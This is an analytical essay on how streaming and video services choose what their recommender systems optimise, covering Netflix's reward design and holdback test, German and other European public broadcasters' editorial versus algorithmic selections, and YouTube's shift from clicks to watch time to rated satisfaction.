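The important difference for a service that learns from plays is that queuing a film no longer does much to get it watched. When a DVD customer made the considered choice to queue a documentary, the company sent it and the customer had it at home, ready to watch. On a streaming service, the customer chooses again every evening from thousands of alternatives, and each time they pass over the documentary, the model gets one more play of something else to learn from. A preference too slight to delay a disc by a whole day could therefore have a larger effect on what people see. This is conjecture,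 because the study measured how long people put films off, not whether they would have stopped choosing them. Customers didn't give up renting highbrow films as they gained experience.

### Rewarding more than a play

Netflix has had a commercial reason to look beyond tonight's choice. In 2015 all its revenue came from monthly subscriptions, so a member who watched for ten hours paid as much as one who watched for forty. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that maximising revenue was therefore nearly the same as maximising the value members got from the service. (Netflix has sold a cheaper plan with advertisements since 2022, which gives viewing hours a more direct value.)

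Cancellations respond very little to any one change in the ranking. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculate that if half the members in a test stay subscribed, detecting a difference in retention of 0.1 percentage points takes about two million people in each group. Netflix therefore judged new algorithms by both retention and the time members spent watching over several months, which it had found to correlate strongly with retention. But a good recommendation may lead to two hours of viewing for a film or sixty for a series, so counting hours gives long series far too much credit, while counting distinct titles probably gives them too little.

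With this method, Netflix sometimes went against what people said they preferred. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show two sets of suggestions for someone who liked the political drama *House of Cards*. People tend to pick the set that includes the original British series because it looks more relevant, but the set that gave more weight to popularity did better in live tests.

*Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) warns that rewarding a recommender for plays alone can promote clickbait. It describes an alternative called a proxy reward, a score that combines several reactions to a recommendation, such as whether the member played the title, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. Suppose Netflix shows each of two titles to 100 people. Ten people play the first and two finish it, while six play the second and five finish it. On plays alone, the first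 wins by ten to six. If each play earns one point and each finish earns three more, the second wins by 21 to 16.

Netflix's engineers choose a reward, train a recommender to maximise it and then test the result on members. If the reward is a poor proxy for satisfaction, a model may predict it more accurately and still leave members no more satisfied, or even less so. The engineers then have to revise the reward.

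A member can take weeks to finish a series, and Netflix wants to update its recommender sooner than that. So it trains a second model to predict the missing reactions from what the member has done so far. This could help the kinds of titles that Quickflix customers put off watching. A documentary series that someone watches in small portions over a month looks like a failure on the first night, but a model trained on similar viewing patterns can give it credit early.

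Netflix still defines satisfaction by what members do. Pan and colleagues mention signals such as plays, skips, finished shows, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, additions to a playlist and renewed subscriptions. None of these signals measures whether the past month of television was what the member would have chosen. A subscriber who stays for the comedies but would have liked more documentaries counts as satisfied.

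### The 2025 holdback test

When Netflix's recommender got better at predicting plays, viewing became less concentrated on a few hits, according to the largest published test of this at Netflix (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*). The holdback test included 8,559,252 subscribers and ran for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other had the version that most members use, which engineers continued to improve.

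The improvements were routine. Engineers changed the design and training of the ranking models, updated their input data and built specialised rankers for particular parts of the screen. They also changed the weights given to plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings in training. None of the updates specifically targeted more popular or less popular titles.

| Measure | Updated system compared with frozen system |
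|---|---|
| Viewing hours | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Distinct titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |

To measure concentration, the researchers squared each title's share of the total and added up the squares. If two titles split the plays evenly, the result is 0.5, and if they split them 90 to 10, it is 0.82. The researchers also sorted titles by popularity into the top 5%, the next 45% and the bottom half. A catalogue of 7,000 titles, about the size of Netflix's in the United States, would have 350 hits, 3,150 moderately popular titles and 3,500 obscure ones. Recommendations and plays moved from the hits to the middle group, and the obscure half hardly gained.

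The effects are small, as expected from two months of maintenance on a mature system. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model built from the choices of two million American users. By its estimates, returning to matrix factorisation, the technique Netflix used a decade earlier, would reduce engagement by 4%, and showing everybody the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%. Either change would also make viewing considerably less diverse. The effect of the two months of updates was about a twentieth of the 4% estimated for matrix factorisation.

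### Why a recommender falls back on hits

Aridor and colleagues attribute the result to the popularity default, which means showing widely liked items when data are thin. Their model has three titles: a superstar, a moderately popular title and an obscure one. Each viewer has one favourite among them. The recommender shows each viewer their favourite if it can identify it, and the superstar otherwise.

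Suppose that out of 100 viewers, 50 like the superstar best, 40 the middle title and 10 the obscure one. At first the recommender can identify half the fans of the middle title and a tenth of the fans of the obscure one. It recommends the middle title to 20 people, the obscure title to one and the superstar to the other 79, although only 50 of them like it best. When better technology raises the shares of fans it can identify to 60% and 15%, it recommends the middle title to 24 people, the obscure one to 1.5 on average and the superstar to 74.5, even though the superstar is as popular as before.

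The default arises from cautious statistics. An appendix to the paper scores each title as

score = general popularity + w × estimated personal taste

where w lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount and quality of the data about that title. Say the superstar has a popularity of 3 and the middle title 2, and the data suggest that a certain viewer likes the middle title two points more than most people do, and the superstar no more or less than they do. If w for the middle title is 0.25, it scores 2.5 and loses. If better technology raises w to 0.6, it scores 3.2 and wins. An obscure title starts further behind and has less data, so its w rises more slowly. Its fans are also few, which limits the gain even when the recommender finds them.

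The model assumes that the middle title gains most, so the evidence for this comes from the experiment. Aridor and colleagues expect the assumption to hold only for fairly mature systems. With very poor technology, the first gains would go to the superstar, and with nearly perfect technology, the last gains would go to the obscure title.

Documentaries and foreign films might well benefit if the ranking defaulted less to popular titles, since people who love them are hard to identify from a handful of plays. Some of the sameness in a feed comes from predicting engagement badly, and better prediction reduces it, which complicates the complaint that engagement ranking gives people the lowest common denominator.

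### More titles, but of what kind?

Members can watch a wider range of titles and still watch the same amount of entertainment. If a member watches a moderately popular crime drama instead of a hit one, viewing is less concentrated on hits, but the mix of genres stays the same. Aridor and colleagues divide titles by popularity, and into films and series, but not by genre. Most of the catalogue is entertainment in any case. Pan and colleagues give the company's mission as "to entertain the world", and Netflix has no public mandate against which anyone could judge the amount of entertainment excessive.

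It is also uncertain whether the new choices suited people better. Members with the updated system gave 0.57% more positive thumbs and "completed" 1.3% more titles. A title counted as completed if a member watched at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes of it on the first day, or all of it if it was shorter, so someone who abandoned a three-hour film after 45 minutes had completed it by all three standards. Because people started more titles, they would probably have completed more even if the suggestions had been no better. As a share of plays, positive thumbs and 30-minute completions fell slightly, while 15- and 45-minute completions didn't change. Viewing hours also grew more slowly than plays, so the average play became about 0.25% shorter.

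The researchers suggest that the extra titles pulled down the average because they were marginal ones that people would otherwise have skipped. When they tried to correct for this, they couldn't tell whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse. They conclude that members found more good things to watch, at about the same average quality. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people were better matched.

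Aridor and colleagues treat the rise in engagement as the key test of whether the shift served viewers, but their own model casts doubt on that test. Each title in the model has a true value to the viewer, where zero is the value of whatever else they could do that evening. A recommendation adds a bonus to the title's appeal at the moment of choice. A viewer whose favourite title is worth −0.4 tonight would normally do something else, but a bonus of 1 raises its appeal to 0.6, so they watch it. According to the paper's proofs, every additional viewer has a favourite worth less than zero, since anyone whose favourite was worth more would have watched something anyway. These viewers may still be better off if the bonus represents the search effort that a recommendation saves, as the researchers interpret it. If it represents only the title's prominence, they would have been better off doing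 something else. The clear gains in the model go to people who switch from a hit to a title they like more, and they don't add to the number watching.

Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that recommending a title to an average Netflix user triples the chance that they play it. But this effect accounts for only about 7% of the difference in play rates between users who see a title recommended and average users who don't. Existing taste explains 51% and good targeting 42%, so Netflix's recommendations mostly reach people who are unusually likely to respond. This is strong evidence that Netflix doesn't simply impose its choices, though the study again measures response by viewing.

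All six researchers behind the holdback test worked at Netflix during the project, and five of the six behind the 2025 estimates held a financial stake in the company. They reported the unflattering results on match quality openly, and outsiders could hardly have run such an experiment. But the company decided what to measure, and both groups in the test had feeds ranked by engagement. A test of whether engagement ranking crowds out documentaries would need a group whose feed was ranked by a different objective, and a count of what each group watched by genre.

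## A German public broadcaster: editors and algorithm compared

German law requires public broadcasters to supply education, information, culture, entertainment and advice, a duty that Netflix doesn't have. Researchers can use these categories to sort a broadcaster's programmes and the legal duty to judge the mix. *Let Me Entertain You* (de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues, 2025) used the categories to compare what one of the country's largest public video platforms had in its catalogue in 2022 with what it recommended and what people watched.

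On the German platform, editors picked one selection of recommended videos for everybody, and an algorithm picked a personal selection for each user. The editors favoured entertainment far more than the algorithm did, although critics of algorithms tend to expect editors to take better care of a public mandate. In *Public service streaming platforms should promote public service content. Why don’t they?* (2025), Bolton, a former BBC editor, blames recommendations based on viewers' preferences for hiding programmes about art, religion and world affairs that people used to come across in the television schedule.

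| Share of | Education | Information | Culture | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos available | 24% | 42% | 16% | 18% |
| Running time available | 27% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Editors' recommendations | 16% | 6% | 8% | 69% |
| Algorithm's recommendations | 43% | 3% | 6% | 47% |
| All clicks | 11% | 8% | 9% | 72% |
| All playback time | 10% | 2% | 6% | 82% |
| Clicks on editors' recommendations | 11% | 5% | 4% | 80% |
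| Clicks on algorithm's recommendations | 38% | under 1% | 8% | 54% |
| Clicks after a search | 9% | 6% | 18% | 66% |

Entertainment made up 18% of the videos, but 69% of the editors' recommendations and 47% of the algorithm's. The algorithm recommended much more education, a category that includes documentaries, than the editors did. Information was the largest category in the catalogue but was nearly absent from both sets of recommendations. Advice accounted for less than 1% of clicks and recommendations, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

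De Zoeten and colleagues suggest that public platforms test a larger role for algorithms, which might reduce the tilt towards entertainment. One of the five researchers, Marcel Hauck, also develops recommender systems for ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster. Judging by these figures, the change would give viewers more documentaries but even less information. The algorithm's share of entertainment was closer to the catalogue's than the editors' share was, but its overall mix was hardly closer. To match the catalogue's mix, the platform would have had to replace about half of either selection.

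### Why editors might choose more entertainment

Editors who choose one page for millions of viewers can't know which of them love medieval history, so a popular drama is the safer choice. The result resembles the popularity default at Netflix. A personalised system can show history documentaries to people who have watched them before and the drama to everyone else.

An experiment at ARD supports this explanation. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, randomly assigned 109,318 registered users to recommendations from one of three algorithms, an editors' list or random selection. Over two weeks, 98% of the editors' recommendations were for the 2% most popular titles, compared with 79% to 84% of the algorithms' recommendations. The editors' list covered 3.6% of the available titles, while each algorithm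 covered at least 70%. Users clicked on 3.6% to 3.9% of the algorithms' recommendations, 1.2% of the editors' and 0.95% of the random ones. The comparison put the editors at a disadvantage because their list stayed the same for the full two weeks. Like Netflix's holdback test, the experiment measured the titles' popularity rather than their subject.

Editors may also be following their employer's strategy. In November 2023 PSM-AP, a research project on public service media, examined the streaming home pages of ten broadcasters in six countries. According to its policy brief, *Streaming public service television in the age of platforms*, most of them filled the space that viewers see first with a Netflix-like mix of fiction, entertainment and documentaries. The brief describes this as a way to attract a broad and younger audience. A broadcaster that wants its streaming service to grow has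 a reason to promote entertainment whether people or software choose the titles.

The near-absence of information is easier to defend, because news goes out of date. A catalogue may hold thousands of old news clips that nobody should recommend, and ARD's recommender excludes news more than 48 hours old. Broadcasters also leave much of their news to television. *Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025) reports that the Flemish broadcaster VRT doesn't promote news or long-running soaps on its streaming service because viewers already know where to find them.

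Germany's two main public channels, Das Erste and ZDF, gave about a third of their 2022 output to information. Entertainment made up 57% on Das Erste and 54% on ZDF. These figures omit culture and come from a separate study, so they are only roughly comparable. The algorithm recommended less entertainment than the channels broadcast, and the editors recommended more. Leaving news to the channels works for people who also watch them, but PSM-AP notes that streaming services are increasingly the "front door" to public broadcasters' programmes. People who only stream may not see the news at all.

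### How much do viewers' preferences matter?

De Zoeten and colleagues conclude that what people watch on the platform depends mainly on the recommendations and comparatively little on viewers' own preferences. They attribute the difference between the catalogue and the recommendations to the editors or the algorithm, and the difference between the recommendations and the clicks to viewers. Editors raised entertainment's share by 51 percentage points, from 18% to 69%, and viewers raised it by another 11, to 80%. The algorithm raised it by 29 points, and viewers by another seven.

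This method underestimates the effect of viewers' preferences, because a good recommender anticipates what they want. If viewers want 70% comedy and a service offers them 70% comedy, their clicks will match the offer, and the method will show no effect from their preferences. A personalised system learns from what people watched earlier, so some of the 29 points attributed to the algorithm must reflect viewers' own past choices. Editors also usually have some idea of what has been popular.

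Searches are better evidence of what people want, since a person who types in a title isn't choosing from a list of recommendations. Entertainment received 66% of clicks after a search, almost the same as its share of the editors' recommendations. Some of these searches will have followed a trailer or a broadcast, so they don't show what people would want without promotion. But people searched for entertainment even though the editors' selection was already mostly entertainment.

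The researchers treat searches as evidence of demand. Culture received 18% of clicks after a search but only 4% of clicks on the editors' recommendations and 8% on the algorithm's, so they infer that both selections served culture poorly. The inference is reasonable and supports part of Bolton's complaint, though it applies to editors as well as algorithms. But by the same reasoning, the 66% is evidence of strong demand for entertainment.

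Viewers were also more selective than the 11-point figure suggests. When editors chose the recommendations, entertainment drew about 1.7 times as many clicks per recommendation as education. The ratio was 1.3 for the algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because the algorithm showed documentaries mainly to people who like them. These ratios are rough because the researchers couldn't tell how prominently each recommendation appeared or whether anyone saw it.

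Education's share of clicks is the best evidence that recommendations matter. Educational videos received 38% of clicks on the algorithm's recommendations, 11% of clicks on the editors' recommendations and 9% of clicks after a search. Perhaps many people will watch educational videos if the service shows them suitable ones. Or perhaps the people who click on personal recommendations are regular users who already watch a lot of documentaries. Education received only 11% of all clicks, which suggests that few clicks came from the algorithm's recommendations.

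The data can't separate these explanations. Nobody assigned viewers at random to one kind of recommendation, and the platform deleted half the clicks, along with some identifiers, to protect users' privacy. Deleting clicks at random should hardly change the percentages, but it prevents researchers from following one person's choices over time. ARD's later experiment did assign people at random, and the users who received random titles would be ideal for measuring preferences, because no recommender had selected those titles to suit their tastes. Hauck and colleagues report how often this group clicked, but not which categories they clicked on.

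Other weaknesses affect the measured size of the tilt. The platform supplied no record of its editors' choices, so the researchers recovered them from the Internet Archive's copies of its pages, which were complete for only 11 of the 15 days. The playback figures cover two months rather than 15 days, and the analysis leaves out programmes for children and teenagers. None of this seems likely to reverse the 22-point gap between editors and algorithm.

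The labels could matter more, because each video had to fit into a single category. If a third of the recommended education videos were true-crime documentaries and the like, counting them as entertainment would raise its share to 61% of the algorithm's recommendations and 74% of the editors', shrinking the gap to 13 points. Entertainment also accounts for 31% of the catalogue's running time, since films are longer than news clips. With that share as the baseline, the editors' excess falls from 51 points to 38, and the algorithm's from 29 to 16.

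### Building a mandate into the ranking

A public broadcaster could, in principle, add its legal duties to the ranking objective. In 2021 researchers interviewed 11 BBC staff and people at six other European broadcasters for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022). The interviewees wanted to reach a wider range of people and be useful to all of them, rather than maximise time spent. But inconsistent descriptions of programmes made it hard to build anything more ambitious than a system that ranks by engagement, because a recommender can't give extra weight to arts programmes, for example, if nobody has reliably labelled them.

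At the BBC, public service values have mostly affected which recommenders it launches and which items it filters out. BBC developers Piscopo, McGovern and colleagues (2024) explain in *Recommenders with values* that they have no clear quantity to maximise, because these values are hard to measure. Instead, editors score a prototype's recommendations, and developers adjust it until the scores reach a set threshold. Rules then block some items and raise or lower the rank of others. Once a recommender is live, the team still judges it by how often people click. The BBC's chief product officer told Iordache and colleagues that the algorithm should first learn what people like, then recommend a wider range of content once it has shown them that the BBC is worth using.

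ZDF has translated its mandate into four measures, which Grün (2023) sets out in *Personalization@ZDF*:

- Coverage is how much of the catalogue the system recommends.
- Novelty is how often it recommends niche content.
- Diversity is how varied its recommendations are.
- Serendipity is how often it recommends something outside a viewer's known interests.

In an early trial, the automated positions at the top of the home page showed 150 different items a day and attracted many clicks. ZDF had also found that forcing some variety into the recommendations helped its business measures. But these measures improve with variety of any kind, and they are no guide to how much education or information people should see.

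VRT had less freedom, because its contract with the Flemish government for 2021 to 2025 required a recommender that broadens people's tastes. It devised a "taste score", which is 0 for someone who watches only one of six categories and 100 for someone who divides their viewing evenly among all six. The media regulator reported that the score doubled between September and December 2022 among users who started with a low one.

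This is one of the few published results for a public service objective, but it is weak evidence that the algorithm worked. People whose first few choices are all dramas will probably watch something else later, so low scores tend to rise anyway. The regulator also gave some of the credit to editors' choices. The score treats all categories alike, so a person who watches no fiction could raise their score by watching some. One of VRT's researchers said an algorithm offering more of the same would be much easier to build and would get people watching. In 2024 the manager of the streaming service said colleagues no longer talked much about broadening tastes and had other priorities.

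The Dutch broadcaster NPO comes closer to including public value in the value formula itself. Every day it asks thousands of people about the public value of programmes they have watched and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender (Meese and Herbertson, 2025, *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*). This rewards what viewers consider valuable after watching, but a programme that few people watch will get few ratings. Swedish Radio instead has journalists label their own stories by public service goal. Labelling by hand is slow, and the European Broadcasting Union has tested whether language models could do it. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) reports promising agreement between the models and experienced editors on qualities such as depth of analysis and relevance across borders. None of these three accounts reports how the approach changed what audiences watched.

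Another option is to learn the weights from editors. *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media* (Maëtz, Guillet and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a tool that the Swiss broadcaster RTS developed to help its staff choose films for television slots. The tool scores each film on its likely audience, diversity, novelty, competition from other channels and the urgency of using the broadcasting rights. The weights depend on the slot, so the tool can score a family film on Saturday differently from a classic on Wednesday.

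The researchers replayed 75 past decisions. A ranking by likely audience alone put at least one film that met the editors' criteria for the slot in its top ten 61 times. Fixed weights chosen with the editors did so 69 times, and the new tool 74 times. The film RTS had scheduled appeared in the audience ranking's top ten only twice, compared with 15 times for the fixed weights and 14 for the new tool. Ranking by audience therefore imitates these editors poorly, at least when choosing among films. But success in this test means agreeing with the editors, and on the German platform, a system that learned to agree with its editors would have recommended more entertainment than the existing algorithm did.

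## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to rated watch time

YouTube has changed its ranking objective several times and publicly explained most of the changes. It has no charter to inform or educate, and nearly all the figures come from the company.

Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who spent over a decade building YouTube's recommendation system, gives its history in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a post on the company's blog. In 2008, the home page ranked videos by number of views, so someone who mostly watched cooking videos saw the latest sports and music. Few people watched what it suggested, and most viewing came from searches and links on other sites. YouTube then began comparing viewers with one another. If people who liked the same tennis videos as you also enjoyed jazz, it might suggest jazz.

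The personalised system treated a click as a sign of satisfaction. But people click before they have seen the video, so a click won by a misleading thumbnail counted as much as one won by an accurate thumbnail. In Goodrow's example, someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match keeps opening videos of fans talking about it in their bedrooms. If the sixth video finally shows the match, the search has produced six views, whereas a good recommendation would have produced one. YouTube had recognised the problem by 2011. *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), which announced the next objective, admitted that YouTube had been rewarding videos for attracting clicks, for example with "cleavage thumbnails".

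### Watch time and the contest with television

*OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* quotes a September 2011 email in which Goodrow proposed to YouTube's leaders that watch time become the company's goal. When YouTube added watch time to the recommender in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. The company reported that total viewing time rose immediately. If so, the average view must have become more than 25% longer. People may have been abandoning fewer disappointing videos, or the system may have been choosing longer ones. The two totals don't show how much each contributed.

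YouTube also credited a video for what people watched after it. In its announcement, YouTube told creators that shortening a video so that more people finished it wouldn't help, because the aim was a longer viewing session. Padding a video wouldn't necessarily help either, since bored viewers leave.

The company openly wanted to compete with television. Its viewers watched over four billion hours a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, and YouTube wanted to become the most important medium in more people's lives. Efrati, in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, reported that executives set a target in autumn 2012 of a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, or about 20% of all the time people spend watching television. That was more than seven times the existing figure. YouTube reached it in 2016, according to YouTube's *You know what’s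 cool?*

In its 2012 announcement, YouTube treated more viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. This inference is risky because, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions lengthen both when content is more valuable and when it is harder to stop watching. Ranking by watch time corrected for videos that people open and immediately regret, but it couldn't detect videos that people regret after watching to the end.

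The switch to watch time also changed which creators did well. According to Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads*, gamers such as PewDiePie prospered in these years, but the main winners seemed to be media companies with enough staff to post long videos every day. It is far easier to fill an hour by playing a game and talking than by researching and scripting a video, which fits the argument that creators make whatever earns engagement with the least work.

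### Teaching a click model to count seconds

To rank videos by watch time, YouTube has to predict how long a viewer would watch a video they haven't opened. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes how YouTube's engineers did this by changing the training of a model that predicts clicks.

An ordinary click model learns from past showings, meaning occasions when a video's title and picture appeared on someone's screen. It estimates the odds of a click, which are the number of showings with a click divided by the number without one. YouTube's engineers gave each click a weight equal to the number of seconds the person then watched, and gave each showing without a click a weight of one. The odds that the model learned then became:

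weighted odds = total seconds watched ÷ showings without a click

Most showings don't lead to a click, so the number without a click is close to the total. The weighted odds are therefore close to the average seconds watched per showing, as these invented figures illustrate.

| | Misleading thumbnail | Match highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Seconds watched per click | 10 | 200 |
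| Ordinary odds of a click | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Weighted odds | 1.11 | 8.33 |
| Actual seconds per showing | 1 | 8 |

The ordinary model would rank the misleading video first, but the weighted model would rank the highlights well above it. One click followed by 200 seconds of viewing counts as much as twenty clicks followed by ten seconds each. But the weights depend only on time, so a second of half-attentive viewing counts as much as a second of a lecture someone looked forward to all day.

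### Valued watchtime

In the 2021 post, Goodrow admits that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. To find out whether people are glad of the time they spend, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched on a scale of one to five stars. It counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give the video four or five stars.

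YouTube uses a model trained on survey answers to predict how viewers who didn't answer would rate what they watch. (Meta has built similar models for Facebook Reels.) YouTube tests the predictions against answers it kept out of the training data. This is a sensible check, but it can only show that the model works for people who answer surveys, and those who skip them may feel differently about what they watch.

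Valued watchtime would reduce entertainment substantially only if people rated entertainment worse than the other things they watch. Suppose someone watches 30 minutes of comedy and gives it four stars, 20 minutes of celebrity gossip and gives it two, and a ten-minute language lesson and gives it five. Total watch time is 60 minutes, of which entertainment takes 83%. Valued watchtime is 40 minutes, because the gossip no longer counts, and entertainment's share falls to 75%. Comedy's own share rises from half to three quarters, because the new measure works against videos that people watch but rate poorly, and this viewer rated the comedy well.

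The survey also doesn't quite measure what bothered Goodrow. People rate individual videos, so their ratings can miss regret about the evening as a whole. Someone can enjoy eight videos in a row, give every one five stars, and still wish they had gone to bed or practised their Spanish. Asking whether they would have preferred to spend the time on something else would come closer.

A YouTube spokeswoman said the recommender shifted towards satisfaction in 2016. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, reported that the company had since adopted two new internal measures, according to people familiar with its plans. One counted all time spent on the site, including time spent on comments. YouTube was still deciding how to define the other, "quality watch time". The change followed complaints from inside and outside the company that watch time had rewarded outlandish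 and offensive videos.

Ratings were unlikely to fix that problem. Most people who watch a video chose it, and devoted fans rate their favourites highly. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, pointed Bergen and Shaw to Red Ice TV, a political channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also mark a video down for reasons unrelated to its quality. When YouTube released its review of 2018, large numbers of people pressed "dislike" to protest against YouTube's treatment of creators.

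### From separate predictions to a learned formula

By 2019 the recommender was predicting several reactions at once. In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019) divide them into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. They argue that no single behaviour reflects a video's value to someone, so the system combines the predictions into a final score. KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019) notes that the paper doesn't disclose the exact objective. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much a like counted relative to viewing time.

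Google's researchers also tried to correct for the effect of their own rankings. People often click on the first suggestion because it is first. Without a correction, a model trained on those clicks overestimates the video's appeal and puts it at the top again. The 2019 system estimates the effect of position separately and removes it from the prediction. If a feed has been putting comedy at the top, this should reduce how much the clicks caused by that position count as demand for comedy.

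The next step was to stop designing the combining formula by hand. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a small neural network that takes the predicted reactions and learns how to order videos for long-term satisfaction. YouTube first used it beside and below the video that someone is watching, then on the home page and in Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos. With a single objective, it ranks each video by:

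score = chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving) × lift

The two chances apply to the moment when the viewer looks at that video in the list. Lift is the satisfaction that follows a click, now and on later visits, minus the satisfaction that would follow if the viewer left without clicking. The subtraction matters because a viewer who leaves will often come back by another route.

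Suppose a viewer who leaves will still get 10 units of satisfaction from YouTube. Clicking on a comedy would raise the total to 12, and clicking on a documentary would raise it to 13. Among viewers who stop at the comedy and either click or leave, 50% click, compared with 40% for the documentary. Multiplying each total by its click rate ranks the comedy first, by 6 to 5.2. Subtracting the 10 units from each total before multiplying ranks the documentary first, by 1.2 to 1. The comedy ranked first without the subtraction because its higher click rate gave it more credit for the 10 units viewers would have had anyway.

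In live tests, the first version of the network raised YouTube's main satisfaction measure by 0.21%, and accounting for people leaving added another 0.66%. When Wu and colleagues removed the subtraction, satisfaction credited to that one list rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. The gains are small and on a measure the company defined, and the paper doesn't report which kinds of video rose or fell.

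### A different rule for news

Satisfaction is a less reliable measure for factual subjects. As Goodrow puts it, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Most people come to YouTube for subjects such as music and entertainment, where clicks, watch time, surveys, shares and likes work well, but he argues that news and information also need a test of quality.

YouTube therefore pays people to assess channels and videos using published guidelines. They consider whether a video achieves its aim, what expertise that requires, what reputation the speaker and channel have, and whether the video is satire. For health, the company also relies on doctors. It trains models to reproduce these judgements and runs the models on every video on the site. In news and information, YouTube gives more promotion to videos that score higher for authority. The models also identify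 "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking the site's rules without doing so, and YouTube demotes it however much people enjoy it.

After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, the time Americans spent watching recommended ones from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

This is an editorial judgement built into a commercial ranking, the kind the BBC found hard to automate because nobody had labelled its programmes consistently. But the authority score mainly determines how news videos rank against each other. Goodrow doesn't describe any rule that reserves a share of the feed for news or gives a good report an advantage over a good sketch. He says watch time on authoritative news has risen "dramatically", but doesn't give a figure or say whether it rose faster than viewing in general. A public broadcaster has to worry about both the quality of its news and how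 much of it people see.

YouTube also has to decide which standard applies to videos that both amuse and inform, such as satire about vaccines.

### When demoting tabloid videos raised watch time

In 2015 YouTube noticed that sensational, tabloid-style videos were appearing on home pages and began demoting them. According to Goodrow, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with placing no limits on these videos, even though the system had been showing them because it predicted that people would watch them. On a service with a billion hours of viewing a day, that would be five million extra hours daily.

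If the old ranking had already maximised total watch time, restricting its options could not have increased it. So the ranking was falling short of its objective. A likely reason is that it scored videos by the viewing they brought soon after a click, while their effect on people's willingness to return took weeks to appear. If a lurid video adds ten minutes of viewing tonight but puts the viewer off a 15-minute visit later in the week, demoting it adds five minutes overall.

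This is good evidence against the idea that every improvement in quality reduces engagement. A company may be able to increase viewing by showing less of something people click on, particularly when the content disappoints them. The result is much weaker evidence that YouTube could demote entertainment in general without losing engagement. People tend to dislike being shown tabloid material even when they open it, whereas many go to the site specifically for comedy and music. The videos that replaced the tabloid ones may also have been entertainment.

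Goodrow doesn't give a margin of error, the number of users or a figure for how far the tabloid videos fell. He also cites the result when addressing whether borderline content gets the most engagement, and a company has little reason to publicise demotions that lost it viewers.

### Does the algorithm follow the audience?

YouTube now denies that it ranks for time. In February 2026 Goodrow testified in Los Angeles at a trial over whether Meta and YouTube had encouraged compulsive use among young people. According to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyer confronted him with the old target of a billion hours a day, and Goodrow replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value. His answer is compatible with the published papers as a description of the present system, but it is hard to reconcile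 with the 2012 announcement, in which YouTube told creators that it was optimising for longer sessions.

Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, gave a fuller account in an interview, summarised by PPC Land, on the company's channel for creators on 1 September 2026. He said YouTube aims for long-term value, which it judges by whether people return and feel that YouTube delivered value. No single metric indicates this well, he said, and YouTube doesn't assume all time is valuable, since a viewer may sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. YouTube weights the metrics differently for different people, and for the same person at different times. Time spent may count for more on a television, while a like may be more informative on a phone, where it takes only a tap.

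This makes sense as engineering, but it means outsiders have no fixed value formula to examine. The available signals also keep changing. In *How we're updating the YouTube Shorts experience* (2026), YouTube announced that it was retiring the dislike button for Shorts and replacing the thumbs-up with a heart.

Beaupré's main claim about the mix of content is that YouTube's recommendations follow what viewers want, or as he put it, "puddles don't cause rain". He said YouTube recommends longer videos because people are watching on televisions and want longer videos there, although creators think YouTube is pushing them. He also attributed the success of short videos to viewers, who feel overwhelmed by choice and have fewer decisions to make in a feed they can swipe through. YouTube's help page for creators makes the same argument under the heading "The algorithm follows the audience".

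Reports about the home page complicate this. Mario Joos, who advises large channels including MrBeast's, wrote in December 2025 that the desktop page often showed only two long videos, down from two rows of six or more, with Shorts taking much of the space. PPC Land's *YouTube's home feed quietly kills long form video discovery* reports that he estimated the choice of long videos had shrunk by up to 80% and found that Shorts traffic from browsing had surged across more than 1,000 channels. Net Influencer describes a similar decline, from two rows of five long videos in 2024 to one row of two or three.

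Joos works for people who make long videos, and his data came from associates who asked not to be named. Layouts also vary by device, account and viewing history. Cord Cutters News' *YouTube Makes a Big Change As It Cuts Back On Shorts* describes a desktop test that did the opposite, filling the first rows with long videos and moving Shorts further down. YouTube may well have tested each layout and kept the one people used more, which would in a sense be following demand. But people can only click on what they are shown, so a page with five Shorts and two long videos will produce more evidence of demand for Shorts than a page with two Shorts and five long videos, as happened with the different selections made by the German broadcaster's editors and algorithm.

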